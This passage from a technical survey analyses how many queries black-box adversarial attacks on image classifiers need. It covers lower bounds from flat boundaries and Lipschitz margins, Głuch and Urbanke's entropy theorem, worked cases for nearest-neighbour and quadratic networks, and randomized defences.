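Unrestricted queries help because a flat boundary extends far beyond the budget. Suppose instead that the classifier is wrong only on points that lie both beyond the boundary and within ε of the image. No linear classifier has an error region of this shape. Every query outside the budget then returns the ordinary label and gives the attacker no information, so the bound q · exp(−d r²/2ε²) holds even when queries are unrestricted.

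Fawzi and colleagues tested whether the boundaries of trained networks behave like flat ones. They measured the smallest change that altered the label, first with no restriction and then within random subspaces. The networks were two versions of LeNet, a small early image network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two larger VGG networks on ImageNet. Averaged over 1,000 images per network, the subspace distances were within 10% of r√(d/m), down to subspaces with a hundredth of the full dimension, where the formula predicts 10r. If the errors had filled only pockets a few times r in size, the small subspaces would mostly have missed them and the measured distances would have been much larger. So for these networks, errors near a typical image seem to continue well beyond the nearest one. Fawzi and colleagues did not test single random lines, which would cross a flat boundary much further out.

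The paper also proves that a slightly curved boundary behaves almost like a flat one. It measures curvature by the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. For the formula to hold, the radius of these balls must be at least about 5r · d/m. That is 500r for a subspace with d/100 dimensions, and more than 15,000r for a single line through a CIFAR-10 image. A pocket with r = 0.1ε fits balls of radius at most 4.5r. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so a boundary that doesn't meet it may still be easy to find.

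### Scores that stay flat

With score replies, the argument for identical misses works only if the score margin stays constant almost everywhere.

Suppose the margin is γ everywhere, including at the image, except for one dip that goes below zero. Suppose also that the margin is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that the margins at two points a distance z apart differ by at most Lz. The argument works for any of the usual norms, provided that L and ε use the same one.

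If Lε is smaller than γ, no adversarial example exists, because the margin starts at γ and cannot reach zero within the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) proves this guarantee for neural network classifiers by dividing the margin over each wrong class by a Lipschitz constant and taking the smallest result. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a version for two classes and shows that restricting the number of layers and the number and size of the weights limits L in a ReLU network. Both works use the ratio γ/L to certify that an input is safe. When the certificate fails, the same ratio determines how many queries an attacker may need.

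Once Lε exceeds γ, there is room for a dip. To get from γ to just below zero, the dip needs a radius slightly larger than γ/L. To count the places where it could be, choose centres within the budget that are at least 2γ/L apart, and continue until no more fit. Balls of radius 2γ/L around these centres then cover everything within the budget, so comparing volumes shows that there are at least

(Lε/2γ)^d

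centres. Dips at different centres do not overlap, so each query rules out at most one. For d = 3,072 and Lε/2γ = 1.01, that leaves about 2 × 10^13 places to check.

The factor of 2 comes from keeping the dips apart. A slightly different proof, which places the centre of the dip at a random point within the budget, avoids it. A given query then lands in the dip with probability at most about (γ/Lε)^d, the ratio of the two volumes, and all misses get the same reply, as before. The attacker therefore needs on the order of 10^13 queries once Lε reaches 1.01 times γ, although no adversarial example exists at 0.99 times γ.

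The jump is even larger for an ℓ∞ budget. The permitted changes form a cube with 2^d corners, each at distance 2ε from all the others. Once Lε exceeds γ, a dip fits at any corner without touching the dips at other corners. To be certain of success, an attacker may have to check nearly all the corners, of which CIFAR-10 has about 6 × 10^924.

### Grid search and the origin of these bounds

Optimisation theorists have studied this problem since the work of Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin in the 1970s, asking how many evaluations a method needs to find a nearly minimal value of an unknown function. Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, considers functions on a cube with sides of length 1 that are Lipschitz with constant L in the ℓ∞ distance. Coming within α of the minimum takes at least (L/2α)^d evaluations in the worst case. For a cube with sides of length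 2ε and α = γ, this becomes (Lε/γ)^d.

Nesterov's proof uses a "resisting oracle", the counterpart of the malicious classifier in the convex case. It returns zero for every query, and when the method stops, the prover puts the minimum in a cell of the cube that contains no query.

Exhaustive search gives an upper bound. For an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker divides the cube of permitted changes into ⌈Lε/γ⌉^d equal cells and queries the centre of each. No point of the cube is more than γ/L from a query, so at least one query must land inside the dip and return a margin below γ. From there the attacker can follow the scores downhill, which takes comparatively few queries. If Lε is between γ and 2γ, there are 2^d cells, one for each corner in the lower bound.

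Benning (2025), in *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization*, shows that this agreement holds in general. The number of evaluations needed to come within α of the minimum is either the smallest number of balls of radius α/L that cover the domain or one less than that. So no method saves more than one query over a grid in the worst case.

Such precision matters when d is large. Hamza Fawzi's lecture notes *Topics in Convex Optimisation* (2019) give short proofs of a lower bound of about (L/3α)^d and an upper bound of about (L/2α)^d. For d = 3,072, the difference between 3 and 2 in the denominators makes the upper bound about 10^541 times the lower bound.

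*Every Call is Precious* (2025) states the lower bound in terms of error. After n evaluations in d dimensions, the best guarantee on the remaining error shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/d). In 3,072 dimensions, a trillion times as many evaluations improves the guarantee by 0.9%.

Knowing L does not help the attacker much either. If a query returns γ, the centre of the dip is not within γ/L of that query, so the attacker can skip that region. Serré, Beja-Battais and colleagues (2024), in *LIPO+*, prove that a family of search methods that works this way quickly turns into pure random search as the dimension grows, and they formalised the proof in the proof checker Lean. In high dimension, the regions that the method can skip make up a tiny part of the whole.

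### What a flat margin leaves out

Gradients do not help against a flat margin, because they are zero outside the dip. Benning analyzes functions whose gradient changes at a rate of at most H. A smooth dip of depth γ needs a radius of 2√(γ/H), and the covering argument still applies. Even with the gradient in every reply, the attacker can do no better than querying a grid. Smoothness reduces the number of queries because it forces shallow dips to be wide, but the number remains exponential in d.

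The same dip is harder to find when the attacker sees only labels, because the label changes only where the margin is below zero. If the margin falls to −β at the lowest point, the misclassified part can have a radius of just β/L. As β goes to zero, the number of queries needed grows without limit. Therefore, no finite number of queries set by L, ε, γ and d alone can guarantee that this attacker succeeds.

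Using d as the exponent also assumes that the dip could lie anywhere. In Benning's theorem, the exponent is the dimension of the set the attacker searches, which may be smaller than the number of coordinates. Suppose a classifier's scores depend on only 50 directions in the input space and the attacker knows which ones. Then 50 replaces 3,072, and for Lε/γ = 1.01 the bound falls from 2 × 10^13 to less than 2. At Lε/γ = 2 it is still about 10^15.

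The most questionable assumption is flatness. *Every Call is Precious* describes the functions behind the lower bound as nearly constant with spikes, and as having "limited practical relevance". Benning similarly argues that grid search ignores the replies to its queries, so it can be optimal only when they reveal nothing. A randomly drawn function is unlikely to be flat at every point the method visits. A large L means only that the margin can change quickly somewhere. The margin may still slope throughout the input space in ways that lead the attacker straight to an error.

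Classical theory removes the exponential by assuming such slopes. One common condition, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, requires the squared gradient to be at least 2μ times the gap between the current value and the minimum, for some positive μ. If the gradient also changes at a rate of at most H, each step of gradient descent multiplies the gap by at most 1 − μ/H. With H = 100μ, about 460 steps are enough to bring the gap down to 1% of its original size, in any dimension. But the condition rules out flat spots everywhere except at the minimum, and Benning considers this unrealistic for the functions that arise in machine learning. An attacker who sees only scores must also estimate each gradient, which takes about d queries if done one coordinate at a time.

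## Uncertainty about the training set as a source of hardness

In the last section, the proof placed a direction or a dip at random, and the attacker had to find it. A real classifier's errors come from training, so a bound for real classifiers needs uncertainty that training itself produces. Głuch and Urbanke get this uncertainty from the training sample. The learner draws its examples at random from a population, and another draw would have led to a somewhat different classifier with errors in somewhat different places. The attacker doesn't know which examples were drawn, or the outcome of any random choices the learning algorithm makes, such as the initial weights of a network.

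### What the attacker knows and has to do

Głuch and Urbanke consider problems with two labels and measure changes to inputs in ℓ2 distance. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows everything about the task and the learning algorithm, so it can work out every classifier that training might have produced, and how likely each one is, before making any queries. It then makes q queries, receives a label for each, and outputs a function p that maps every input x to a point p(x) at most ε away.

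The best possible rule moves a fraction η of all inputs into the error region, and the attacker succeeds on a training run if its own rule moves at least a fraction η/2 there. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries q with which some attacker succeeds with probability at least 1 − κ over the training runs. The basic definition sets the allowed failure probability κ to 0.01, and a general version allows any κ and any fraction in place of a half.

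A lower bound is stronger if it holds even for an attacker with this much knowledge. Giving the attacker this knowledge also lets us describe the range between the two usual threat models by the number of queries, q. At q = 0 the attacker has only its prior knowledge, and as q grows it approaches the white-box attacker.

The attacker must commit to one rule for all inputs because Głuch and Urbanke modelled the definition on an attack that Papernot and colleagues published in 2017. In that attack, the attacker queries the target to label a set of inputs, trains a substitute network on them, and uses the substitute to make adversarial examples without querying the target again. The definition excludes attacks that make new queries for every image, such as the one by Ilyas and colleagues. Głuch and Urbanke accept that the number of queries per image is an equally valid question but do not pursue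 it.

The attacker's target is half the possible damage because a fixed share of inputs can be impossible to reach. If only 10% of inputs have adversarial examples, no attacker can fool the model on 20%. Aiming for half also lets the attacker skip borderline inputs, which the perfect attacker in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* cannot do.

Because the attacker's target is half of the possible damage, the target is zero when no input has an adversarial example, and every attacker succeeds without a query. A query complexity of zero can therefore mean either that the classifier is perfectly robust or that it is perfectly predictable, so the number can't be interpreted without η.

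The framework also needs a perturbation budget ε too small to change an input's true label, because Głuch and Urbanke compare the classifier's label at the perturbed point with the true label of the original input. If a perturbation of size ε could move an input across the true boundary, even a perfect classifier would have positive adversarial risk.

### The entropy theorem

Consider an attacker who makes no queries and always outputs the same rule. It will succeed on some training runs by luck. Let P be the highest probability with which any single fixed rule succeeds. Głuch and Urbanke prove that

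q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/P).

If no fixed rule works on more than one training run in a million, an attacker who must succeed on 99% of runs needs at least 20 queries. Reducing the required success rate lowers this bound only slightly, to 19 queries for 50% and 14 for 1%.

The proof uses the decision tree from the counting argument in the first section. Each of its at most 2^q leaves now holds one perturbation rule.

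Each training sample produces one classifier, which gives one sequence of replies and so leads to one tip. The tips therefore divide the possible training samples into at most 2^q groups, and the attacker uses the same rule for every sample in a group. Within a group, the attacker succeeds only on the samples for which that rule works. Those samples have total probability at most P, because no fixed rule works with probability greater than P.

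The samples on which the attack succeeds have total probability at least 1 − κ. Given that the attack succeeds, the probability that it ended at any particular tip is therefore at most P/(1 − κ).

The entropy of a random outcome is the average of log₂(1/probability) over the possible outcomes, and identifying the outcome takes at least that many yes-or-no questions on average. Here the outcome is the tip. No tip has a probability above P/(1 − κ), so the entropy is at least log₂((1 − κ)/P). The attacker's queries identify the tip, so the attacker needs at least log₂((1 − κ)/P) queries on average.

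Plain counting leads to the same formula, but the entropy argument also gives a lower bound on the average number of queries over the successful runs. An attacker who sometimes stops early therefore gains nothing on average.

Głuch and Urbanke define their attacker as deterministic and say they expect randomness to make no fundamental difference. For this theorem it makes no difference, because fixing the attacker's random bits gives a deterministic attacker that succeeds with probability at most 2^q · P. The average over those bits is therefore also at most 2^q · P. If the learning algorithm uses random bits, the tips divide up pairs of a sample and a string of random bits, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

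Variation in the decision boundary between training runs raises the lower bound only if it stops one attack rule from working on many runs. The paper's summary of the theorem, "The higher the entropy of decision boundary the better", therefore slightly overstates the result. Suppose every training run produces a boundary with random detail far from the data, plus one flaw near the data that is always in the same place. The boundary has very high entropy, but a single fixed rule exploits the flaw every time, so P is 1 and the bound is zero.

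### A bound that grows with accuracy

P is hard to calculate, since it involves every possible perturbation rule. Głuch and Urbanke therefore derive a second theorem from three conditions that are easier to state:

- At every point within ε of a possible input, at most a fraction Cδ of training runs give the wrong label, where C is a constant.
- At least 99% of training runs give an adversarial risk of η or more.
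- At least 99% of training runs give an ordinary error rate of δ or less.

For an attacker who must succeed on 99% of runs, they then prove that

q ≥ log₂(η/(3Cδ)).

To see why, we can fix a rule p and draw a table with a row for each training run and a column for each input. A mark in a cell means that the run misclassifies the moved input p(x). Since p(x) is within ε of x, at most a fraction Cδ of each column is marked. At most a fraction Cδ of the whole table is therefore marked, and the same is true of the average row.

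Next, we delete the runs with low adversarial risk or a high error rate. They make up at most 2% of the rows, so the remaining rows are on average at most Cδ/0.98 full. For p to succeed on a remaining run, marks must fill at least η/2 of its row. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction 2Cδ/(0.98η) of the remaining rows can be that full. This fraction replaces P in the entropy theorem. The attacker succeeds on at least 97% of the remaining runs, so q is at least log₂(0.97 · 0.98 · η/(2Cδ)). The constant 0.97 · 0.98/2 is about 0.475, and rounding it down to a third gives the stated formula.

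If C = 1, the bound is about 64 queries when η = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻²⁰, which are roughly the values for a quadratic network on synthetic data described in the next section. With the same C, the bound is about 5 queries when η = 1 and δ = 0.01, meaning that every input has an adversarial example and the classifier gets 1% of unaltered inputs wrong.

The bound rises by one query each time the error rate δ is halved, so cutting δ from 10% to 1% adds 3.3 queries. According to NIST, recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. For the bound to reach 1,000, δ would have to be about 3 × 10⁻³⁰².

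Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that accuracy and robustness may conflict. Głuch and Urbanke present the theorem as an answer, calling the two "foes no more" when the attacker's queries are limited. The theorem shows that better accuracy can increase the number of queries an attack needs, but at the error rates of ordinary image classifiers the increase is only a few queries.

### When training runs make the same mistakes

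The theorem depends mainly on Cδ, the maximum fraction of training runs that may err at any one point. The proof does not need the condition on the ordinary error rate, which serves only to give δ its meaning. If δ is the average error rate, C = 1 means that errors are spread evenly, with no input harder than any other and no perturbed input harder than an unaltered one.

A learner that cannot represent the true boundary violates this condition badly. Suppose the true boundary is curved and the learner can only draw straight lines. Given plenty of data, every run draws nearly the same line and errs in nearly the same places, so the attacker needs no queries, even if it has seen no training examples. More data makes the attack easier because it reduces the variation between runs.

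Neural networks can represent far more, but their errors are also very uneven. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. Their average accuracy was 94.42%, so if errors were spread evenly, each test image would be misclassified in 5.6% of runs. Test image 776 was misclassified in 63.8% of runs. Cδ is therefore at least 0.638, and the bound is negative even for η = 1.

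That image is not an isolated case. Jordan also found that errors on different images are almost independent across runs. The number of errors per run then has variance Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ), where eᵢ is the fraction of runs that get image i wrong. By Jordan's figures, this variance is about 210 and the average number of errors, Σ eᵢ, is 558 out of 10,000 images. The difference between them, Σ eᵢ² ≈ 348, is the average number of images that two separate runs both get wrong. Two runs therefore share about 62% of their errors, whereas they would share less than 6% if every image were equally likely to be misclassified.

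Jordan's networks all had the same training set, but Głuch and Urbanke's attacker is also uncertain about the training set. Drawing a new training set for each network does not improve the bound much. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) describes a pattern that Nakkiran and Bansal had found a year earlier: two networks trained on separately drawn datasets disagree on new inputs about as often as either of them errs. If both err at rate δ and disagree at rate δ, they must share at least half of their errors. This is possible only if there are some inputs that at least half of all training runs get wrong. Cδ is then at least 0.5, and the bound is again negative.

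Many errors also remain when the network's design changes. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) compares 13 variants of ResNet-18, a common image network. All 13 misclassified the same 14.3% of images. If each had independently misclassified a random half of the images, all 13 would have been wrong on only about one image in 8,000.

The theorem can be fixed to allow for hard images, because its proof averages over the columns of the table and a few crowded columns don't invalidate it. For each input, let the worst-case fraction be the largest fraction of training runs that err at any single point within the budget, and let t be the average of this fraction over all inputs. The same proof then gives a lower bound of log₂(η/(3t)) queries.

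Here t is the share of inputs on which the best rule chosen without any queries fools the network, on average. It is at least the average error rate, because one such rule leaves every input unchanged. For Jordan's networks t is at least 5.6%, so even the repaired bound is at most 3 queries. A bound of 10 queries would require t to be 0.03% or less. Adversarial examples that transfer between networks raise t much further, and a later section gives measured rates.

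An attack can need many queries even when t is large. Markov's inequality uses only the average damage a rule does, not how much the damage varies between runs. If a fixed rule does nearly the same damage on every run, and that damage is slightly below the target, its probability of success can be tiny even though its average damage is high. The bound for nearest-neighbour classifiers in the next section uses this fact by applying the entropy theorem directly.

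For the quadratic network, Głuch and Urbanke justify the limit on errors at single points by a symmetry that photographs lack. The data are spread evenly over spheres, so no direction is special and one would expect errors to be equally likely in all directions. They assume, without proof, that perturbed points are at most C times as likely to be misclassified as unaltered ones.

### Hidden random bits

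An attacker may obtain the training set, especially if it is public, but still lack the random bits used in training, which have a large effect on a neural network's weights. *The Butterfly Effect* (Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues, 2025) found that extremely small changes early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, though this effect fades quickly as training continues. An attacker who repeats the training with another seed therefore shouldn't expect to reproduce the target's weights. The resulting network may still make many of the target's errors, since Jordan's networks, which differed only in their seeds, had most of their errors in common.

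The designer can also add randomness. Głuch and Urbanke describe a defence that can wrap any accurate classifier. It combines random partitions of the input space with randomized smoothing, which classifies noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. The defence at most doubles the ordinary error rate and guarantees a query complexity of at least a constant times g/(√d · ε), where g is the distance between the two classes, d is the input dimension and ε is the perturbation budget. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so ignoring the constant, guaranteeing 100 queries requires ε to be at most about g/5,500.

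### Why counting bits cannot give exponential bounds

The entropy theorem cannot give a bound larger than the number of bits needed to describe the classifier. If b bits are enough, training can produce at most 2^b different classifiers, and at least one of them has probability 2^(−b) or more. Someone who always outputs a fully informed attacker's best rule against that classifier succeeds with at least that probability. P is therefore at least 2^(−b), and log₂((1 − κ)/P) is at most b.

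A linear classifier for CIFAR-10 has 3,073 parameters. At 32 bits each, that is 98,336 bits, so the theorem cannot give a lower bound above 98,336 queries. For a network with 10 million parameters, the limit is 320 million queries, which would still be enough to stop any real attacker, so the limit does not explain why the bounds for trained networks are so small. It does rule out a bound that grows exponentially with d for any model whose size grows only polynomially. Głuch and Urbanke imagine a defence that guarantees 2^Θ(d) queries and say that it "would arguably solve the adversarial robustness problem", but their theorem could prove such a guarantee only for a classifier with an exponentially long description.

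The relevant description is the shortest one, given what the attacker already knows. An attacker who has the training set and the exact training program may lack only a 32-bit seed, in which case the ceiling is 32 queries, however large the network is.

The ceiling limits only what this method can prove, so the true number of queries can be far higher. An extreme example, from *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, is the family of classifiers that single out one point of the plane, which has VC dimension 1. If the point lies on a grid with 2^32 positions along each axis, 64 bits describe the classifier. But every query that misses the point gets the same answer, so an attacker who has to find it needs about 2^63 queries on average, or 9 × 10^18. Głuch and Urbanke also note that query complexity can greatly exceed the VC dimension, and they leave its exact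 relation to the number of parameters open.

### Later changes to the definition

In a follow-up, *Adversarial Robustness*, Głuch and Urbanke (2021) concede that their query bounds, like related bounds for attackers with limited computing power, "show security only for some synthetic distributions". The attacker in this paper sees the classifier but does not know all the true labels, whereas in the original framework it knows every true label but has to discover the classifier.

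The new attacker is "strong" if, for any classifier it is shown, it can produce misclassified inputs at random, in proportion to how often they occur. There is no perturbation budget. The learner shows the attacker one classifier after another and trains on the errors it gets back. Głuch and Urbanke prove that, within a number of rounds proportional to the VC dimension and to a power of the logarithm of 1/(target error), with probability at least 2/3, either the learner reaches the target error or the attacker fails to be strong against one of the classifiers. Learning from ordinary examples takes exponentially more, a number proportional to 1/(target error). So if the attacker cannot learn the task from that few examples, it must fail to be strong against at least one classifier. This security depends on the difficulty of learning, and the result does not limit the number of queries.

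*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), co-written by Głuch, limits the size of the circuits that attacker and defender can run. It defines a transferable attack as a batch of inputs on which every defender up to a given size makes many errors, and which no such defender can reliably tell from ordinary inputs. *Bits Leaked per Query* still measures information, but the secret is a target property that can take any number of values, and the analysis does not use the training sample.

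## Nearest-neighbour classifiers and quadratic networks

The entropy theorem gives a large bound only if no single perturbation rule works on more than a tiny share of training runs. Głuch and Urbanke look for this property in two learning algorithms, each on its own synthetic task. The errors of the nearest-neighbour classifier are scattered over many separate places, and those of the quadratic neural network could lie in any direction.

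### Gaps between training points

A one-nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one. In the first task, the inputs lie on two parallel line segments in the plane, each of length m and a distance g apart. An input's label is the segment it lies on. The training set has about 2m random points, an average of one per unit of length. The attacker's budget ε is g/10.

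A point on the upper segment is at least g away from every training point on the lower one, so the classifier can get it wrong only if no upper training point lies within g of it. This happens in the middle of a gap longer than 2g between neighbouring upper training points. An attacker who moves the point down by g/10 can use somewhat shorter gaps. If the nearest upper training point is a horizontal distance a away, the moved point is closer to the lower segment when a² + (0.1g)² exceeds (0.9g)², which means a exceeds about 0.89g. A gap of 1.79g is therefore long enough. A fraction e^(−1.79g) of gaps are at least this long, or about one in 214 for g = 3.

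An attacker who knows where the long gaps are can do a little better by also pushing points sideways, towards the middle of the nearest gap. Without queries, an attacker can't tell whether to push left or right.

The proof considers any perturbation rule fixed in advance. The damage the rule does in one gap depends only on the training points nearby, so gaps that are far apart contribute almost independently. The proof groups every k-th gap together, with k large enough that gaps in the same group are far apart, and bounds each group's total damage separately. The chance that the overall damage exceeds its average by a fixed percentage therefore falls exponentially with m. The best informed rule exceeds this average by a fixed percentage, so a rule chosen in advance comes close to it on only an exponentially small share of training runs. By the entropy theorem, the attacker then needs a number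 of queries proportional to m, even to succeed on only one run in ten.

The bound is tight up to a constant factor, because an attacker can find the long gaps by querying evenly spaced points along both segments. Głuch and Urbanke do not compute the constant, which depends on g.

A straight line fitted to the same data is far easier to attack, because two binary searches can locate it, however large m is. A support vector machine, which picks the line with the widest margin, places it almost exactly midway between the segments when m is large. The query complexity is then zero because a budget of g/10 produces no adversarial examples.

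### The damage that needs no queries

The nearest-neighbour theorem applies to an attacker who must do nearly all of the possible damage, a share 1 − λ, where λ depends on g. The basic definition of query complexity requires only half, and the result is completely different with that threshold.

For g = 3 and large m, the classifier gets about 0.22% of unaltered inputs wrong. An attacker who makes no queries and moves every point straight towards the other segment raises this to about 0.41%. The geometry of the gaps limits even a fully informed attacker to about 0.57%. The attack without queries therefore reaches at least 71% of the highest possible error rate, so the query complexity is zero when the target is half of that rate, and the order-m bound applies only to the remaining error.

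It also does not protect individual inputs. To attack one input, the attacker only has to search a small disc around it, and the number of queries this takes does not grow with m.

Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that nearest-neighbour classifiers behave similarly in higher dimensions. They note that such a classifier may need about 2^(d log d) training points to learn the task described next, which would make the bound equally large. But the defender would first have to collect all those training points.

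### Two concentric spheres

The second task comes from *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018). The inputs lie on two spheres centred at the origin, with radii 1 and 1.3, and each input's label is the sphere it lies on. Most of the experiments used dimension d = 500.

They first trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points. It made no errors on 20 million test points, yet an attack that moved along the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

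To see where such errors come from, they turned to a quadratic network, which has one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. In suitably rotated coordinates z₁, …, z_d, this network computes

α₁z₁² + … + α_d z_d²

and answers "outer sphere" if the sum exceeds 1. Its decision boundary is therefore an ellipsoid centred on the origin. On the inner sphere the squares add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the α's and can exceed 1 only if at least one α does. On the outer sphere the squares add up to 1.69. The network is therefore perfect exactly when every α lies between 1/1.69, or about 0.59, and 1.

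With 50 million training points, the quadratic network learned a perfect boundary. With one million, 325 of its 500 α's were outside the permitted range, but its estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰. (A figure caption in the same paper gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹.)

A simpler example shows how a classifier can have the wrong boundary and still be so accurate. Suppose one α is 2 and the other 499 are 0.8. A point on the inner sphere is then misclassified only if its coordinate along the axis with α = 2 exceeds 0.41 in absolute value. A typical coordinate is about 0.045, and only about one point in 10²¹ is misclassified. Yet a typical point is only about 0.42 from the error region, much closer than it is to other random points.

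Gilmer and colleagues prove a similar result for any classifier on this data. If a classifier misclassifies 1% of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error for d = 500 is at most about 0.10, wherever the errors lie. This average distance is greatest when the errors form a single spherical cap, and the trained networks came close to this limit.

Głuch and Urbanke put the adversarial risk of the quadratic network at about one half for ε near 0.18, but Gilmer and colleagues report that distance for the ReLU network. The figure also makes sense only for moves along the sphere, because moving a point 0.18 straight outward from the inner sphere takes it past radius 1.15, where the true label changes under Głuch and Urbanke's definition. Their own bound for very accurate networks, from the accuracy theorem of the previous section, uses ε = 0.1.

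A classifier for the spheres can be robust. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) points out that a linear model that uses only an input's distance from the origin is robust. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that learns an almost perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of data.

The results for spheres do not carry over directly to images either. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error region that covers 1% of the inputs but is 6.59 away on average. For an ordinary trained network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance was only 1.3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that sphere geometry alone probably does not explain adversarial examples on real images.

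### One random cap

The spheres look the same from every direction, so training is equally likely to produce any orientation of the ellipsoid. An attacker may know the likely lengths of the axes but still has to find their directions.

The ellipsoid is difficult to analyse exactly, so Głuch and Urbanke replace it with a simpler error region, a cap that covers 1% of a randomly chosen sphere and points in a random direction. They set ε to about 2.33/√d, just large enough for half of that sphere to lie within ε of the cap. For d = 500, ε is about 0.10.

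The lower bound starts from two caps in nearly perpendicular directions. Some points can be moved into either cap but not into their overlap. A perturbation rule can move each such point into only one cap, so it cannot do nearly all of the possible damage to both. Two random directions in high dimension are almost always nearly perpendicular, so any fixed rule works for only an exponentially small share of caps. The entropy theorem then gives a bound of order d.

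The proof's constants are poor. As written, it covers only attackers who do about 99.96% of the possible damage. "Nearly perpendicular" means within 1.8 degrees of a right angle, so the bound grows by only about one query for every 1,400 dimensions. For an attacker who must succeed on 99% of runs, the bound is 4 queries for d = 3,072 and about 110 for d = 150,528.

For the cap, though not for the nearest-neighbour classifier, the restriction to attacks that do nearly all of the possible damage seems to come from the proof. The argument can use 30 nearly perpendicular caps instead of two. To do half of the possible damage to each, a rule must move points into 7.5 of them on average, but a move of length ε can reach only about five, so no rule can do this for all 30. In high dimension, 30 random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so any one rule still does that much damage to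 only an exponentially small share of caps. The bound remains of order d, with an even smaller constant.

In the matching attack, the attacker queries random points on both spheres and averages those that the classifier gets wrong. These points all have a component towards the centre of the cap, while their other components mostly cancel out. The attacker then moves every input by ε in the direction of this average. Głuch and Urbanke prove that a number of queries proportional to d is enough to do half of the possible damage. For d = 500, the attack takes roughly 14,000 queries, because only one query in 100 on the relevant sphere finds an error.

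They also write that limiting the attacker's queries lets a classifier withstand perturbations about √d times larger than it could against an unlimited attacker. This comparison relies on an estimate from their earlier work that a cap grows by a factor of about (1 + ε)^d when the attacker can move points by ε. For d = 500 and ε = 0.01, that factor would be about 145, but a cap covering 1% of the sphere grows only to about 1.8%, so the claimed gain does not follow.

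### From one cap to the network

The step from a single cap to the trained network is a conjecture. Głuch and Urbanke expect the network to be at least as hard to attack because its errors contain more randomness. But more error regions also give the attacker more targets, and the previous section showed that randomness alone does not raise the bound.

Two models with k smaller caps are meant to narrow the gap. If the caps point in independent directions, an attacker facing a single cap can make up the other k − 1 and compute their effect on each reply. Any successful attack on k independent caps therefore gives an attack on one small cap with the same number of queries. If the caps are fixed relative to one another and the whole arrangement is rotated at random, the attacker can't make up the others without knowing where the real one is. It needs k real queries to the single cap to simulate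 each query to the full arrangement, so the bound shrinks by a factor of k.

Both arguments also depend on an unproved "Cap conjecture", under which an attacker needs order d queries against one small cap even to do only 1/(2k) of the possible damage and succeed on only 1/(3k) of runs. If the conjecture is true, an attacker needs order d queries against k independent caps and order d/k against k caps in a fixed arrangement.

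The ellipsoid resembles the fixed arrangement because its axes are always perpendicular. With 325 bad axes out of 500, d/k is about 1.5, so even if the conjecture is true, this argument implies almost no protection for the network in the experiment.

In the other direction, Głuch and Urbanke guess that about d² queries are enough to attack the network, since an ellipsoid is described by about d² numbers. They do not give an attack, but one is easy to outline if the attacker may query any point. Along any ray from the origin, a binary search finds the distance t at which the label changes, and 1/t² is a linear function of the ellipsoid's d(d + 1)/2 unknown coefficients. Searching along d(d + 1)/2 well-chosen rays therefore determines the ellipsoid. For d = 500 there are 125,250 rays, so at 20 queries per ray the attack takes about 2.5 million queries.

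### Adding randomness on purpose

A defender can also add the missing uncertainty itself. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2019) presents the universal defence mentioned in the previous section. The defence cuts the input space into random cells less than g across, where g is again the distance between the two classes, and labels each cell by a majority vote of the original classifier over the inputs in it. No cell contains inputs from both classes, so a cell gets the wrong label only if the original classifier was wrong on at least half of its inputs. The defence therefore at most doubles the ordinary error rate.

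An adversarial perturbation now has to move the input into a different cell. A suitable random partition separates two fixed points a distance ε apart with probability at most about √d · ε/g, so an attacker who doesn't know the partition rarely succeeds with any particular perturbation. Earlier replies don't help the attacker if the defender draws a new partition after every query. Keeping each partition for k queries weakens the guarantee on the probability of an error by a factor of k.

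This gives the guarantee of order g/(√d · ε) queries. With g = 1 and ignoring the constant, the guarantee reaches 100 queries for a CIFAR-10 image only if ε is below about 0.0002. In an image with 256 levels per colour value, scaled from 0 to 1, the smallest possible change is one step in one value, which has size 0.0039. The guarantee of 100 queries therefore covers only changes that are too small to make in such an image.

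Keeping the partition secret helps. If the attacker knows it, the permitted perturbation is of order g/d instead of g/√d, which is about 55 times smaller for d = 3,072.

The defence also needs a very large number of unlabelled inputs, enough to hold a vote in nearly every cell that matters. In the simplest version of the defence, the cells are cubes with sides of g/√d, and for g = 1 there are about 10^5357 of them in the space of CIFAR-10 images. If the data lie on a surface of much lower dimension, far fewer cells matter. Głuch and Urbanke also suggest voting over random points in a cell instead of real inputs. This needs no extra data, but they cannot prove that it works, because an accurate classifier may behave arbitrarily away from the data.

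### Learning from attacks

In all of these results, the classifier does not learn from attacks. In the follow-up described in the previous section, *Exponential Separation between Two Learning Models and Adversarial Robustness* (Gluch and Urbanke, 2021), the defender trains on the counterexamples that a strong attacker returns.

The two line segments show why counterexamples are so much more useful than random examples. With g = 3 and m = 10,000, about 50 gaps are long enough to cause errors on unaltered inputs. Fewer than one in 400 new random examples lands in a misclassified stretch, whereas every counterexample does. Adding a counterexample to the training set with its correct label splits the gap, usually into two pieces too short to cause further errors on unaltered inputs. Roughly 50 counterexamples therefore remove most of these errors, which would take many thousands of random examples.

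A real attacker, unlike the strong attacker in the theorem, could keep returning errors from one small region of the input space, or use an error without letting the defender see it. The defender also has to find out the correct label of each counterexample.

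## Recovering the gradient from scores

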